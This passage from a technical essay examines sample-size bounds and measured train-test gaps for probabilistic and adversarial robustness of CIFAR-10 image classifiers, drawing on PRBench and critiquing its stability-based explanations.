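The amount of data required depends on the gap between the tolerances, through the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)². This factor is 400 when a classifier is judged at ρ = 0.10 against the best classifier at ρ* = 0.05, and 10,000 when it is judged at 0.02 against the best at 0.01. In both cases ρ is twice ρ*, but the second comparison needs 25 times as much data, or about 32 times with the logarithm at τ = 0.05 included. For CIFAR-10, the factor of 10,000 is no better than the 8,700 from counting perturbations, though both bounds leave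 out unknown constants.

These amounts of data are sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that a learner needs 10,000 times the VC dimension. The amounts are also far too large to guide practice. The ResNet-18 in PRBench has 11.7 million parameters and trains on 50,000 images, so even the ordinary VC bound gives no useful guarantee for it. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the training risk at ρ*, which no practical method does for a neural network.

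### What worst-case training guarantees

Setting ρ* = 0 suggests a comparison with the classifier in the class that has the lowest adversarial risk. Raman and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst-case training loss gives a classifier whose probabilistic risk at ρ is at most that lowest adversarial risk plus τ. The factor in the sample size is now 1/ρ², and the proof uses the capped loss as its ramp.

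The learner doesn't need to know the sampling distribution. The same training procedure has this guarantee for any distribution on the perturbation set that a tester fixes in advance. The guarantee doesn't hold for all distributions at once, because some are concentrated on a single adversarial example.

The factor is 100 at ρ = 0.1, 10,000 at ρ = 0.01 and a million at ρ = 0.001. It has to go to infinity as ρ tends to zero, because proper learning against an attacker can be impossible, as Montasser and colleagues showed. The theorem also gives the smallest ρ that a training set of a given size can support. Ignoring the logarithm, that ρ shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

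The theorem partly explains PRBench's finding that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness. In PRBench, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 is about 49% accurate under attack, and about 82% of all test images pass at ρ = 0.01. If 49% were close to the best that any network in the class could do, the theorem would guarantee only about 49% at any tolerance. The rest must come from random noise being much weaker than an attack, which the theorem doesn't use.

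Raman and colleagues also apply the idea to the radius. A learner can train against a large perturbation set and be evaluated on a smaller one. This works if every error in the smaller set belongs to a ball of errors in the larger one, because a finite grid of perturbations will then contain a point in each ball. For linear classifiers through the origin, training at three times the final radius is enough, and the extra factor in the amount of data required is proportional to the number of input values.

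### Measured gaps between training and test data

The theorems cover the worst data distribution for a class. For an actual network, one can measure the gap directly by subtracting its test score from its training score. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues did this for average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise and for accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. These are the gaps for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

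| Training | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.08 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.24 | 3.98 | 0.00 |
| Uniform noise | 4.83 | 6.24 | 0.04 |
| CVaR | 3.90 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| ALP | 5.26 | 5.93 | 8.44 |
| MART | 6.84 | 7.23 | 17.40 |
| KL-PGD | 7.28 | 7.06 | 14.57 |
| CLP | 8.05 | 7.94 | 15.32 |
| TRADES | 10.29 | 10.22 | 16.12 |
| PGD | 11.40 | 11.01 | 25.02 |
| AT-PR | 11.69 | 11.81 | 27.43 |

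Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise training and CVaR consistently have smaller gaps than adversarial training. That is mostly right, but at radius 0.08 uniform noise has a larger gap than ALP.

A small gap between training and test accuracy isn't necessarily a good sign. The network with standard training has no gap under attack because its accuracy is zero on both sets. The PGD-trained network resists attacks on about 74% of its training images and 49% of its test images, a gap of 25 points.

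The noise gaps can't use the same denominator as PRBench's robustness scores. The PGD-trained network scores 99.63% at radius 0.03 on correctly classified test images, so the gap there could be at most 0.37 points. The gaps probably cover all images. If so, they are mostly the ordinary difference in clean accuracy between training and test images, and they provide little evidence about whether robustness itself carries over to new data.

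#### The stability argument

To explain the gaps, Zhang and colleagues use uniform stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the resulting network on any input. A stable algorithm can't depend much on its particular examples, so it must perform similarly on new ones. For adversarial training with T steps of gradient descent and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, their bound is

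gap in loss ≤ 1/n + ( 2G² + n·G·s ) · T / ( B · (n − 1) )

G limits how fast the loss changes with the network's parameters, and B limits how fast its gradient changes. s allows for sudden jumps in the gradient, which occur because a tiny change in the parameters can change which perturbation is the worst. With T fixed, the G² term vanishes as the amount of data grows, but the term with s approaches G·s·T/B. Since s grows with the radius ε, the bound is looser for larger perturbations.

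Training on random noise has s = 0, because an average of smooth losses is smooth. CVaR does not have s = 0 in general, although Zhang and colleagues claim it does. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and the loss is (w − 1)² for half of the perturbations and (w + 1)² for the other half. At ρ = 1/2, CVaR is the larger of the two, and its slope jumps from −2 to 2 at w = 0. CVaR can therefore have the same kind of jump as adversarial training, most obviously when the sample is so small that CVaR is just the largest sampled loss.

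Their explanation of the differences among adversarial methods has a similar problem. They attribute PGD's large gap to the lack of a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. ALP, CLP, TRADES and MART have such a penalty, and their gaps are smaller. But KL-PGD also lacks the penalty, and its gap under attack, 14.57 points, is smaller than that of every penalized method except ALP. KL-PGD differs from PGD only in how it finds the perturbations, so the search method seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

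The bound is also only an upper limit, so a method can have a larger bound without having a larger gap. The bound grows with the number of training steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the training set, as it does with a fixed number of passes over the data, even the G² term stops shrinking.

PRBench trains each CIFAR-10 network on the same 50,000 images, so the gaps it reports don't show how much any of the methods would benefit from more data. One could measure this directly by training the same networks on 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 images and plotting the share of all test images that pass at each ρ.
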